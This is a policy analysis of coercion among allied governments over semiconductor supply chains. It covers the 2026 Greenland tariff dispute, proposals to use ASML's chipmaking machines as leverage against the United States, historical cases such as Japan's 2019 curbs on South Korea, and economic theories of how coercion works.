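On 17 January 2026 President Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that would last until the United States was allowed to buy Greenland, a Danish territory. The Financial Express' *Trump's Greenland tariffs prompt calls for unprecedented EU counter-steps* (2026) lists the targets as the EU members Denmark, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France and the Netherlands, plus Britain and Norway. DW (2026) reported that the rate would be 10% from 1 February and could rise to 25% if there was no deal by 1 June. Trump had stated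 both his demand and the penalty for refusing it, so this was a clearer case of coercion than most of the chip disputes.

French President Emmanuel Macron wanted the EU to invoke the Anti-Coercion Instrument, but Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni was among those who hesitated. Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, said the EU was prepared to use "very sensitive measures", according to Fox Business' *Europe considers countering US with trade 'bazooka' over Greenland*. The eight targeted governments warned of a "dangerous downward spiral" in a joint statement (The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Greenland tariffs spark calls for unprecedented EU ‘bazooka’ countermeasure*).

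EU institutions tried diplomacy first and kept quicker forms of retaliation in reserve. One was a package of tariffs that Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, put at €93 billion. The EU had shelved it in 2025 after reaching a trade deal with Trump. According to Newswav's *EU holds back trade ‘bazooka’ as it seeks diplomatic solution*, leaders in the European Parliament also postponed a vote on carrying out that deal. It would have removed EU duties on many American industrial goods.

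Trump dropped the tariffs on 21 January, citing a "framework" agreement with NATO on Greenland (Agence Europe's *EU27 will attempt to develop a joint response*). EU leaders met the next day anyway and reportedly told the Commission to speed up preparations for using the instrument.

The law probably deserves little of the credit. An examination and a Council vote take nearly 180 days at the usual pace, but the first tariffs were due 15 days after the threat and the increase after 135. The tariff package and the stalled trade deal were more immediate threats. Markets may have mattered more than either. *How Could Europe Respond to Future U.S. Threats to Greenland?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that American shares and the dollar fell after Trump repeated that he would like to own Greenland.

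### Who wanted to use ASML

The public proposals to use ASML against the United States seem to have come from analysts and commentators rather than governments. On 21 January, Fortune (2026) published a list of European options from the financial group Macquarie, which included export taxes on goods that are hard to replace, such as chipmaking equipment. A commentary in Social Europe recommended export tariffs on products exempt from US import tariffs, since the exemptions suggested that Washington feared higher prices at home. Its best example was ASML's machines.

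Penny Naas of the German Marshall Fund told DW that the instrument allowed export controls on "critical inputs for US supply chains", but that it took time to implement. An opinion article reposted on the forum Lemmy by the user very_well_lost argued that slowing or stopping exports of ASML's machines to both the United States and Taiwan would halt American investment in AI, but conceded that this would be "extremely painful for the Dutch economy".

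An export tax fits the regulation better than an export ban, because the Commission could set the rate to match the harm done by American tariffs. ASML would probably pass much of the tax on to its customers, since nobody else makes EUV machines. Its finance chief, Dassen, said the company was ready to pass on most of the cost of American tariffs, according to Quartz's *Chipmaking giant ASML says it can't be certain of growth in 2026*. A ban is much harder to keep proportionate, because shutting down the most advanced chip plants in the United States could easily cost more than a 10% tariff on six EU countries.

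Including Taiwan would be even harder to justify, because Taiwan had not coerced anyone. But leaving it out would greatly weaken the threat, since Nvidia still relies heavily on TSMC's Taiwanese factories.

### What a cut-off would do

The US plants most exposed to a ban are those making the most advanced chips. Intel uses EUV machines in Oregon and Arizona, TSMC uses them in Arizona, and Samsung's new plant in Texas needs them. Plants making older chips have more choice, because Nikon and Canon in Japan sell machines for less demanding layers. A ban on new machines would first delay expansion, while existing production lines kept running.

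Withdrawing service would affect those lines sooner. An EUV machine produces light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, and the residue gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light. Engineers have to clean or replace such parts regularly. Tom's Hardware points out that the thousands of ASML tools in China all depend on the company for parts and servicing, and American plants depend on it in much the same way. As at the Korean plants in China, output would fall once spares ran out, probably over weeks or months.

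ASML also has engineers and facilities in the United States. The EU could try to stop the Dutch parent company from sending parts and software, but Washington could order the American subsidiary to keep working with whatever it already had.

ASML and the United States depend on each other. ASML relies on its San Diego light sources and often ships parts back and forth across the Atlantic. An American rule triggered by a single US component would cover nearly everything ASML builds, according to Tech Policy Press. If Washington withheld light sources in return, ASML could not finish the machines that need them for any customer. American companies would suffer too, since they buy chips from TSMC and SK Hynix, which need those machines to expand.

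The Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, but it could not easily impose a retaliatory ban alone. The EU sets trade policy, and the regulation's preamble states that member states acting alone cannot counter coercion with trade-policy measures. The Netherlands could refuse licences on national security grounds, but it would struggle to defend that reason if it had announced the refusals as an answer to tariffs.

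Under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the other member states could outvote the Netherlands and restrict ASML's exports. They would have good reasons not to, because the Commission has to limit harm to European companies and seek the widest possible support among governments. It would also need Dutch officials to enforce the ban.

Besides withholding parts, the United States could end ASML's tariff exemption or withdraw the 2024 exemption that leaves most licensing of Dutch machines to the Dutch government. It already has a possible security argument for doing so. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has told ASML's executives that the US government believes one of the company's EUV machines may have reached China in breach of the export ban, Tech Policy Press reports. During the Greenland dispute, Trump also promised "big retaliation" against European countries that sold US government bonds (Irish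 Examiner's *Europe's best tools for countering Trump*).

A complete cut-off would therefore be a poor first step, and the threat of one would not be very credible. The threat of an export tax would be more credible, because the EU could impose the tax without stopping chip production on either side, and could raise it later. The tax might still provoke the same retaliation as a cut-off.

### Does the law deter pressure or invite escalation?

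The Commission presents the instrument mainly as a deterrent. Its guidance, quoted by the German Marshall Fund, says the instrument "will be most successful if there is no need to use it". On this view, a government that expects a damaging response from 27 countries will be less willing to pressure one of them. *Europe Should call Trump’s Bluff on Greenland*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, adds that Europe's international credibility would collapse if it gave way again.

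The opposite worry is that the EU would start a fight it could not win. The German Marshall Fund points to Europe's reliance on American technology and financial markets, and doubts that proportionate measures would deter a government willing to accept economic harm for political gain. *Keep ice cool*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggested buying time, partly because the US Supreme Court might soon strike down many of Trump's tariffs, as it did a month later. Delay is less attractive in a dispute over parts and servicing, where the damage grows as machines wear out.

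Both views assume that European governments would agree to act. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, published in November 2026, counted 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The countries directly targeted or especially exposed never made up the majority needed for a finding of coercion. The broadest episode involved seven countries, and 12 member states did not appear in the data.

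This shows how much the instrument relies on solidarity. The Greenland threats were aimed at six EU members, but the MATCH Act would fall mainly on the Netherlands, which would have to persuade at least 14 other members to risk American retaliation over ASML. A vote could still succeed, because governments can support a neighbour even when they have nothing at stake.

Lukas Schaupp, who wrote the paper, proposes letting the Commission alone decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments keep control over countermeasures. Schaupp argues that such a finding imposes no economic cost on the other country, so fear of retaliation should not block it. But the German Marshall Fund thinks merely opening an investigation would send a major political signal. If Washington saw it that way, it might retaliate before the EU had restricted anything, and governments would reasonably want a vote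 before taking that risk.

The EU does not appear to have used the instrument by early December 2026. It came close after Trump's broad tariffs of April 2025, but the two sides settled. After the Greenland dispute, the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that nobody had yet used it. In November, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) wrote in *Europe needs new trade tools* that whether member states could agree to use it was still an open question.

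The MATCH Act may be the next test. EU trade ministers discussed a response on 30 November. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, called a joint European reaction very important but would not name any measures, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026). If the Commission waited for the bill to become law before opening an examination, the Senate version's 150-day deadline would probably expire before the Council voted.

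The Commission planned to propose a faster tool on 9 December, which would let it limit access to the EU market before completing an investigation (B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026)). The tool would speed up restrictions on imports, but not on exports of ASML's machines. The Commission has also announced a solidarity mechanism for member states facing coercion or trade retaliation (Fondation Robert Schuman's *Faire payer la coercition économique*), and this could matter more to the Dutch. If the mechanism shared out the losses, the Netherlands would find it easier to resist American demands, and other governments might find it harder to treat ASML as a purely Dutch problem.

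## What the cases share, and what theories of coercion among allies predict

The five disputes have little to do with China. Only the pressure on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers was about joint controls. The other four began over forced labour, Soviet gas, investment in American factories, and Greenland.

| | Japan and South Korea, 2019 | Soviet gas pipeline, 1982 | Dutch and Japanese toolmakers | Korean and Taiwanese tariff deals | Greenland, 2026 |
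|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | Individual licences for three chip materials | Ban on US turbine technology, even in goods made abroad | US authority over foreign machines and their American parts | Tariffs, some in force and some threatened | Threatened tariffs |
| Demand | Arbitration or another settlement of forced-labour claims | Tighter limits on Soviet trade | Match US controls on tools for China | Investment in the United States | Sale of Greenland |
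| Link to the China controls | None | None, though the partners shared controls on the Soviet bloc | Direct | Indirect: the same chipmakers need US licences for plants in China | None |
| Warning | 3 days | 4 days | 150 or 240 days in the 2026 bills | Months, for the chip tariff | 15 days |
| Duration | Nearly 4 years | 5 months | Since 2022 | Since 2025 | 4 days |
| Outcome | Korean concession in 2023, perhaps for other reasons | Pause in new gas contracts, but the pipeline went ahead | New controls in 2023 and 2024, then Dutch opposition | $350 billion from Korea; $250 billion plus credit guarantees from Taiwan | Trump dropped the threat without a sale |
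| Diversification by the target | Fast for hydrogen fluoride, partial for EUV photoresist | A French firm could have replaced General Electric within years | None visible for ASML's American light sources | Samsung and SK Hynix are testing Chinese tools | No time for any |

In every case the coercer made its demand to a government, but companies would have borne most of the loss. The United States was the coercer in four of the five cases, so the comparison is a better guide to American behaviour than to how Japan or the Netherlands would use a chokepoint.

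The measures with the shortest warning gained little. Japan's licences and the pipeline ban took effect within days, and the targets held out. Korea and Taiwan made the largest promises, and they had months to bargain over a chip tariff that had still not taken effect by July 2026. But they were also paying general tariffs, so their promises can't be attributed to the threat alone.

The kind of demand may matter more than the warning. Governments can compromise more easily on a promised investment, which can be any size, than on the sale of Greenland, because territory is harder to divide.

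Targets found new suppliers most quickly where good ones already existed, as with hydrogen fluoride.

No international tribunal ended any of these disputes, and the US Supreme Court's ruling against the general tariffs only led Trump to replace them.

### Taiwan's two-day threat to South Africa

Partners can also use chips against countries outside the coalition. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan's economics ministry announced that exporters would need prior approval to ship 47 products, including chips and memory, to South Africa. South Africa had downgraded and renamed Taiwan's representative offices and wanted the main one moved out of the capital, Pretoria. Taiwan blamed Chinese pressure for these actions. Two days after the announcement, Taiwan's foreign ministry asked for the measure to be suspended because South Africa had agreed to talks, the Taiwanese news agency CNA reported.

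Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) described the curbs as the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a country closely allied with China. The approval requirement was not yet in force, although Bloomberg wrote that it was. According to Taipei Times (2025), the ministry had posted the notice only on its own bulletin system, and it first had to publish the rule in the Cabinet's gazette and wait two months. Taiwan probably never held up any shipments.

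The episode meets all three tests for coercion, since there was a demand, a threatened loss, and a suspension as soon as the other side moved. But the threatened loss was tiny, because Taiwan had exported only about $4 million of the listed goods to South Africa in the previous year, according to another Taipei Times report (2025). That is about 15 minutes of TSMC's current revenue. South Africa may have cared more about the public quarrel than about the chips, and it agreed only to talks, without giving way on the status of the office.

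Taiwan may also have had its own reasons to stop. African Business' *Taiwan hits South Africa with chip export controls* (2025) reports that officials worried that political interference in the chip market could undermine confidence in TSMC. If so, Taiwan had risked its reputation with every customer to put pressure on one that bought very little. In November, however, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said export restrictions were still "among the options under assessment", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025).

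### Nexperia: harm to partners without a demand

The dispute over Nexperia hurt partners far more, although nobody was trying to coerce them. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and other products. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself the power to block or reverse the company's decisions, because it feared losing chip technology and production capacity. On 4 October China barred exports of chips from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of the company's output.

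Carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America soon ran short of parts, and Honda cut production. China began to allow exemptions in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19.

The Dutch government had demanded nothing from Germany or Japan, and neither country could have ended its carmakers' shortage by changing its own policy. The harm to them therefore does not meet the test for coercion. China's export ban, which also hurt carmakers in other countries, does look like coercion of the Netherlands, because Beijing wanted the Dutch to reverse their intervention.

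A carmaker without chips may not care whether a government cut it off on purpose or by accident, because it has the same reason to look for a second supplier either way.

### Who is able to coerce: control of hubs

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, try to explain which governments have this kind of power. They describe the world economy as a set of networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than anyone else. Hubs grow because newcomers tend to connect to whoever is already well connected, services often become more useful as more people use them, and firms at the centre learn faster. Companies build these networks to save money, but governments can then reach much of the world by controlling a few companies.

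A government can use a hub to watch what passes through it, which the two political scientists call the "panopticon effect", or to cut others off, the "chokepoint effect". To do either, the government must have the hub within its physical or legal reach, and must have laws and agencies capable of giving the hub orders.

Their two main examples show why both conditions matter. Banks in more than 200 countries send payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging cooperative based in Belgium. The United States and its European allies could together use SWIFT to monitor payments and exclude banks. The internet's hubs were on American soil, and US law let the government collect data from them. But the United States could not exclude other countries from the internet, because it had no comparable institution for ordering American internet companies to cut them off.

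This theory fits the toolmakers well. Farrell and Newman expect governments to need one another's cooperation when an industry's hubs are spread across several countries, as chipmaking's are. Washington has sought Dutch cooperation while threatening to extend US law to ASML's machines.

The theory also helps explain Europe's weakness, because authority over ASML's exports is split between The Hague and Brussels. Farrell and Newman found a similar problem in finance, where fragmented regulation meant the EU could use SWIFT only if its members agreed unanimously.

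The Korean case also includes a small panopticon effect, since US officials learn about SK Hynix's investments from its yearly equipment plans, whether or not they refuse it a licence.

The other cases fit less well. Farrell and Newman distinguish hub power from two older kinds, the power of a large market and one country's dependence on another for a particular good. The tariffs on Korea, Taiwan and European countries used market power. Japan's restrictions on hydrogen fluoride exploited ordinary dependence, though EUV photoresist is closer to a hub.

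A theory about who can coerce does not predict who will. Japan could have restricted photoresist in any of its earlier quarrels with South Korea but did not. Farrell and Newman do make one prediction about allies, that they are the countries best able to build alternatives if the United States abuses its position. European governments have the money and the engineers, and they already control some of the hubs. So far, the chip cases offer little support for this prediction. Korean companies have diversified more than European ones, partly because their problem was easier.

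### Why an ally might give in more readily

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) compares two cases of economic pressure. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but it did not withdraw. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop new settlements in the occupied territories. This pressure was much lighter and came from an ally, yet a new Israeli government agreed to stop them in 1992.

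Drezner argues that governments look beyond the present dispute. If two countries expect to clash often, a concession today gives the coercer more leverage next time and makes the target look easy to coerce. An adversary will therefore accept heavy losses to avoid giving in. An ally that expects few clashes has less reason to worry about the next one, and mostly compares what it would lose by giving in now with what it would lose by holding out.

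The same logic makes the coercer more cautious. Against an adversary, it may accept a costly standoff just to avoid looking weak. Against an ally, it will act only if a standoff would hurt the ally much more than itself. Combining the two gives four predictions:

- If few future conflicts are likely and the target would suffer much more than the coercer, it makes significant concessions.
- If few conflicts are likely but the two would suffer about equally, nobody attempts coercion.
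- If many conflicts are likely and the target would suffer much more, it makes moderate concessions.
- If many conflicts are likely and the two would suffer about equally, coercion happens anyway and gains little.

In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) theorizes that allies should face coercion less often than adversaries but concede more when they do. He reports statistical tests that strongly support the theory.

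Japan and South Korea fit Drezner's theory even though both are allies of the United States. The theory bases its predictions on whether states expect future conflict with each other, and these two had quarrelled for decades and had good reason to expect more quarrels. It correctly predicts that South Korea would hold out for years.

The Korean and Taiwanese tariff deals also fit, since two partners with few serious conflicts with Washington promised very large sums. But both rely on the United States for their defence, so they may have conceded because they feared losing military support rather than because they weren't worried about future disputes.

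The 1982 pipeline ban fits the theory worst. The European governments were close allies and the ban cost American companies business, so the theory predicts that Washington would either hold back or gain a good deal. Washington went ahead and gained little. A defender of the theory could plausibly say that American officials misjudged the costs because they did not expect European governments to order companies to deliver. But the theory is not much use for prediction if any failure can be explained as a miscalculation.

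Having already restricted its exports twice, the Netherlands now has reason to expect a series of American demands. Drezner's theory implies that this expectation should make it resist harder, even if the new demand is no more burdensome than the old ones. Its open opposition in 2026 is consistent with this, but the MATCH Act also goes further than earlier demands, which could by itself explain greater resistance. During the Greenland dispute, some Europeans argued against yielding for a similar reason, that they expected more demands to follow.

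The five cases cannot show whether allies face coercion less often than adversaries do. That would require a count of threats against adversaries and a count of threats that were never made public.

### Threats that never become public

The missing threats could change the overall conclusion. A target that believes a threat and would rather give in than be cut off should give in before restrictions begin. The cases that reach actual restrictions will then include too many stubborn targets, and someone who studied only those cases would conclude that economic pressure rarely works.

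In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) examined 195 disputes in which the United States used or threatened economic penalties over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. US law required officials to announce threats formally in these areas, which made the threats easier to find. In 69% of the disputes, the United States never imposed the penalty. The target made significant concessions in 66.7% of those cases, compared with 41.7% of the cases where the penalty took effect.

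| Subject of the dispute | Success when the US only threatened | Success when it imposed the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 56% of 71 cases | 33% of 15 |
| Labour standards | 58% of 26 | 0% of 7 |
| Environmental rules | 92% of 38 | 53% of 38 |

The gap has the same direction in all three areas, although for trade it just misses even a lenient threshold for statistical significance. Targets give in to threats partly because they expect the coercer to follow through, so the gap doesn't mean that a government should threaten and never act.

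These were mostly disputes over ordinary regulation, while export controls touch on security. Drezner argues that the bargaining has the same structure in both kinds of dispute, and gives some evidence that lists of cases leave out security disputes too. The standard catalogue of sanctions had 116 cases, only five of which ended at the threat stage. One list of Russian pressure on other countries in the 1990s had five episodes, with a success rate of 40%, while a more thorough search found 39, with a success rate of 59%.

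Both sides have reasons to keep quiet. A government that gave in does not want its voters or other rivals to know. The coercer may want to protect its gains, hide that it backed down, or spare an old ally embarrassment.

All five cases became public, so they probably make pressure on partners look less effective than it is. The most likely hidden success is the unpublished January 2023 understanding between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. A private demand may also have been behind the 2025 withdrawal of the Korean chipmakers' standing authorisations.

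However, the lack of a record is not evidence of a secret threat. The record also omits threats that failed quietly and threats that officials dropped because they expected them to fail. The 2023 controls are equally consistent with ordinary persuasion. The minutes that show what Reagan's advisers thought about the pipeline sanctions were secret at the time, and the equivalent papers on ASML may stay closed for decades.

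### When compliance costs less than losing access

Neither theory says exactly how much a coercer can demand. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, have a formula for it. Their model has one dominant country that controls an important input, such as financial services. Other governments first decide how far to let their companies rely on it. The dominant country then makes each company a take-it-or-leave-it demand and threatens to cut it off if it refuses. In slightly simplified form, a company complies if:

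V − C ≥ V₀

V is the company's profit with access to the input, before it meets the demand, and V₀ is its profit without access. C is the full cost of complying, including any payments and lost sales. The condition can be rearranged as C ≤ V − V₀, so the dominant country can impose a cost no greater than the profit the company would lose without access. The three economists measure power by this difference.

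Suppose a chipmaker in a partner country buys all its machines from one supplier country. To use invented figures, the chipmaker earns $10 billion a year with the machines and would earn $4 billion without them. The supplier country demands that the chipmaker stop selling to certain customers, which would cost the chipmaker $5 billion a year. The chipmaker complies because it would still earn $5 billion a year, more than the $4 billion it would earn without the machines.

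Now suppose the chipmaker had already been paying $2 billion a year to develop a second supplier. Its profit with access falls to $8 billion, but its profit after a cutoff rises to $7 billion. It would refuse the same demand, because complying would leave it with $3 billion (8 − 5), less than the $7 billion it would earn after a cutoff.

| Invented figures, $ billion a year | One supplier | With a second supplier |
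|---|---|---|
| Profit with access (V) | 10 | 8 |
| Profit without access (V₀) | 4 | 7 |
| Largest demand it would accept (V − V₀) | 6 | 1 |
| Response to a demand costing 5 | Complies | Refuses |
| Profit left after the largest demand | 4 | 7 |

The second supplier is a kind of insurance. If nobody ever makes a demand, the chipmaker has wasted $2 billion a year. If it thinks the largest possible demand will come with probability p, it expects to earn 10 − 6p billion dollars a year with one supplier and 8 − p billion with two. The second supplier is worth paying for when p is above 40%.

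Clayton and colleagues find that a country's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control of an input. Going from 85% to 95% of the supply matters a lot because it cuts the share left for everyone else from 15% to 5%. This suggests that partners could gain much of their security by diversifying a little in the few inputs where one supplier controls nearly all of the supply. The finding also fits the limited leverage that Japan got from hydrogen fluoride in 2019.

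But the model assumes that each company is so small that the dominant country loses nothing by cutting it off, and that no other country can make threats of its own. ASML doesn't fit the first assumption, because American companies depend on its machines and cutting it off would hurt them too. A threat that satisfies the inequality can still fail if the target doesn't believe the coercer would carry it out.

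*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) brings in the coercer's losses. In its bargaining model, the concession is half the difference between the political pressure on the two governments during a cutoff:

concession = ½ × (pressure on the target − pressure on the coercer)

If the target scores 10 and the coercer 4, to use invented numbers, the concession is worth 3, half the difference. If the public in the target country believes that giving in to coercion is wrong, it tolerates some shortages before blaming its leaders, which might reduce the target's score to 6 and the concession to 1. The Greenland case seems closer to this model than to the other one, since American markets suffered too.

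The inequality also applies to companies, whereas the MATCH Act's first demand is directed at governments. In a separate paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that pressing a government can be worthwhile because it may influence domestic companies that the coercer cannot easily reach directly. The Dutch government can order ASML to comply, while Washington could only punish the company for refusing. But a government can also order its companies to defy the coercer, as the British and French governments did in 1982.

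### Why a supplier might limit its own power

A supplier country that could demand $6 billion from the chipmaker might do better by promising to take less. If the chipmaker expects the largest possible demand, it pays for the second supplier, and the supplier country can then extract at most $1 billion. If the supplier country instead commits in advance to taking no more than 20% of the chipmaker's profit, or $2 billion, the chipmaker stays with one supplier, because it keeps $8 billion that way and would keep only $7 billion with a second.

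Both sides are $1 billion better off with the promise than without it, because nobody spends $2 billion on a second supplier. The example leaves out the machine sales that the supplier country would lose if the chipmaker had an alternative, so the gain from restraint could be larger.

Clayton and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their basic model, unless the dominant country commits to limiting the share it takes, every other country stops using its services entirely and its power disappears. They call this result "stark", and their fuller model produces only a tendency in that direction. If the dominant country commits to taking a sufficiently small share, both it and the others are better off. They suggest that this is one reason powerful countries set up international organisations whose rules bind them too.

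The supplier country is most tempted to break its promise after the chipmaker has trusted it, because the chipmaker then has no second supplier and the country can still demand $6 billion. The model assumes that the commitment holds and doesn't explain what would make a government keep it.

Partners might doubt such a promise because of American practice since 2023. The United States withdrew the open-ended authorisations for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China about two years after granting them, and the March draft of the MATCH Act would not oblige officials to lift restrictions on a country that gave in.

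Taiwan's retreat over South Africa may show a more reliable kind of restraint. Taiwan had no treaty to obey. If African Business is right about the motive, it held back because frightening TSMC's other customers would have done Taiwan far more harm than any South African concession could offset.

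## How the fear of coercion affects joint controls on China

Pressure between partners could weaken the joint controls on China in three ways. Governments might delay or narrow their own controls. Companies might remove the American parts that bring their products under US law. Governments might hide weak points in their chip supplies, in case a partner used the information against them. Delays and narrow rules are easy to find, but fear of partners is rarely the best explanation for them. The other two effects are plausible, but there is almost no direct evidence of either.

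### How far partners have matched US controls

Japan's controls took effect nine and a half months after the American ones of October 2022, and the Dutch controls followed in September 2023. Both governments had announced their plans in March, which gave Chinese factories time to stock up. A Financial Times analysis cited in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

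| | Main steps | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Controls from October 2022, widened in October 2023 and December 2024; a rule on remote access to advanced chips in November 2026 | Has let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 since December 2025 |
| Netherlands | Limits on EUV machines from 2019; advanced immersion machines from September 2023; older immersion machines from September 2024; some measuring and testing equipment from April 2025 | Lists goods, not Chinese companies |
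| Japan | 23 types of equipment from July 2023; certain electron microscopes and newer transistor technology in September 2024; plans for 21 more items in January 2025 | Officials do not start from a presumption of refusal |
| South Korea | A wider export-control law in August 2024, but no matching controls by March 2025 | Washington applies its own rules to Korean high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools |
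| Taiwan | Licences for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment bound for China; Huawei and SMIC added to its list of restricted companies in June 2025 | TSMC-made chips have reached Huawei through another Chinese company |

The partners are closer together than they were in 2022, but their controls still differ in ways that matter to a Chinese buyer.

### Unable or unwilling?

Most partners have export-control laws designed to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Their main control lists come from groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, where all members, including Russia, must agree to an addition. Adding an item can take up to three years. A government that wants to restrict chipmaking tools sooner needs legal power to act outside these groups. Allen and Goldston, writing for the think tank CSIS, compared those powers as they stood in March 2025.

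| | Add goods to its own list | Restrict named companies | Restrict unlisted goods used in advanced chipmaking | Control goods made abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | Only through EU sanctions | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | Only over weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | No | No |
| South Korea | Probably, alongside other countries | Only under UN sanctions | No | No |
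| Taiwan | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their 2023 controls under existing laws, including a Japanese law from 1949, so a lack of legal power cannot explain why they waited. Legal limits do help explain why their controls were narrower than the American ones, because the Netherlands cannot blacklist a Chinese chipmaker by itself and EU sanctions need the support of every member state.

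This could become a problem under the MATCH Act, which would require controls on particular Chinese plants. Dutch officials could refuse licences for listed machines going to those plants, but they would need new powers to stop unlisted ones. Washington could then penalise the Netherlands for failing to do something that Dutch law did not allow.

However, a government that lacks the legal power to impose an export control can often change its law. South Korean law had allowed export controls only on goods listed by the established international groups. A 2024 amendment added controls based on "equivalent" cooperation among other groups of countries, which could cover an arrangement like the one between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

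Licensing decisions are better evidence of what governments want, because officials usually have discretion over them. American officials generally presume that they will refuse a licence to sell controlled chips to China. Japan chose not to adopt that presumption for its 2023 controls. Allen and Goldston conclude that willingness and enforcement, as well as missing powers, help explain the gaps between partners.

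### Does fear of partners explain the reluctance?

South Korea offers a rough test, because Japan coerced it in 2019. If fear of Japan had been the main reason Seoul stayed out of the joint controls, it should have joined after the two countries reconciled. Japan restored South Korea's trusted status in July 2023, and Seoul widened its export control law a year later. By March 2025, it had not used the new power to match the Dutch and Japanese controls. Seven months is not long to draft export rules, but the delay suggests that Seoul had other reasons to hold back.

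Japan and South Korea also became closer while the 2019 restrictions were still a recent memory. Bell and Collinson, in *The China factor in Japan and South Korea's rapprochement*, count 12 meetings between President Yoon and Prime Minister Kishida by September 2024. The governments planned talks on chip manufacturing, and in August 2023 they agreed with the United States at Camp David to cooperate on supply chains.

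Bell and Collinson, of the University of Technology Sydney, attribute part of this change to China. Japanese and Korean companies had once gained from Chinese factories that did cheaper, labour-intensive work, but those factories became competitors as they moved into cars, batteries and chips. China had also punished South Korea economically for accepting an American missile-defence system in 2016, and both Japan and South Korea relied on Chinese minerals. North Korea's weapons tests and Yoon's own priorities also pushed Seoul towards Tokyo, so it is hard to say how much China contributed. Still, coercion between the partners did not prevent them from cooperating four years later.

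Governments may recover from such a dispute faster than companies do. A minister can restore a trading partner's status with one decision, but a chipmaker that has paid to approve a second supplier has little reason to drop that supplier.

No published survey appears to have measured how much officials, companies or voters in these countries trust one another as chip suppliers. The nearest evidence is a 2020 poll of 3,000 Japanese businesspeople about China, taken a year after Japan's restrictions on South Korea. In the poll, 46% said Japanese companies should reduce joint investment with Chinese companies and research bodies. Almost a third wanted to cut economic ties with China completely, and slightly more than a third disagreed. The poll did not measure how wary respondents were of South Korea or the United States.

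The record also suggests that American pressure does not always weaken joint controls. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence and persuaded them to restrict EUV exports. The Dutch defence ministry concluded in a 2020 memo that further exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO country more likely to face advanced weapons. It also mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States. The Dutch government seems to have responded to both the appeal and its own view of the danger.

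Germany followed a similar course. In March 2024, American officials asked it to stop China from getting optical parts made by Carl Zeiss, which supplies ASML, but the government was reluctant. In July, Germany added equipment for inspecting and etching wafers to its national control list. German officials told Allen and Goldston that they did this to align with American controls.

In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) calls the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands a political success. She credits persistent diplomacy, technical consultations, a clear security case and goodwill built through cooperation on Russia, though she admits that goodwill is hard to measure. If she is right about its role, threats could get Washington one control but make the next one harder to negotiate.

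The best evidence that fear of coercion affects joint controls on China is the Dutch position in 2026. The Netherlands is openly resisting new controls, partly because of how Washington is seeking them. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, and Prime Minister Jetten later called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

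IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government cited both sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML in rejecting the act. American pressure may have reached its limit with the Dutch, who are resisting further controls, but they have not yet repealed the ones Washington already obtained.

### Lost sales and Chinese retaliation

A simpler explanation for partners' reluctance is that controls cost them money. About half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment went to China in the first three quarters of 2024. In 2022, customers in China bought roughly 60% of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, although this includes companies such as Apple that assemble their products there.

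Japan adopted controls despite its large sales to China, so sales alone do not predict which governments will act. But Japan's controls still allowed many profitable sales. South Korea's position differs because memory chips are both its largest export and the product Washington most wants it to restrict.

South Korea's dependence on Chinese buyers also seems less important than it was. Its chip exports to all countries reached $56.4 billion in October 2026, almost half of its total exports that month. According to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026), the Bank of Korea warned that this boom relied on a few countries and companies, with Taiwan linking Korean memory makers to American customers. Losing Chinese sales should therefore worry Seoul less than it did in 2022, and American pressure should worry it more.

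Some American controls could even benefit a partner. According to *South Korea's AI hub hopes rise* (Lee, 2026), the Commerce Department's November 2026 licensing rules for advanced AI chips might lead companies to build data centres in South Korea instead of in the countries the rules affect. But South Korea has limited electricity to spare, and its own companies have invested in some of those countries.

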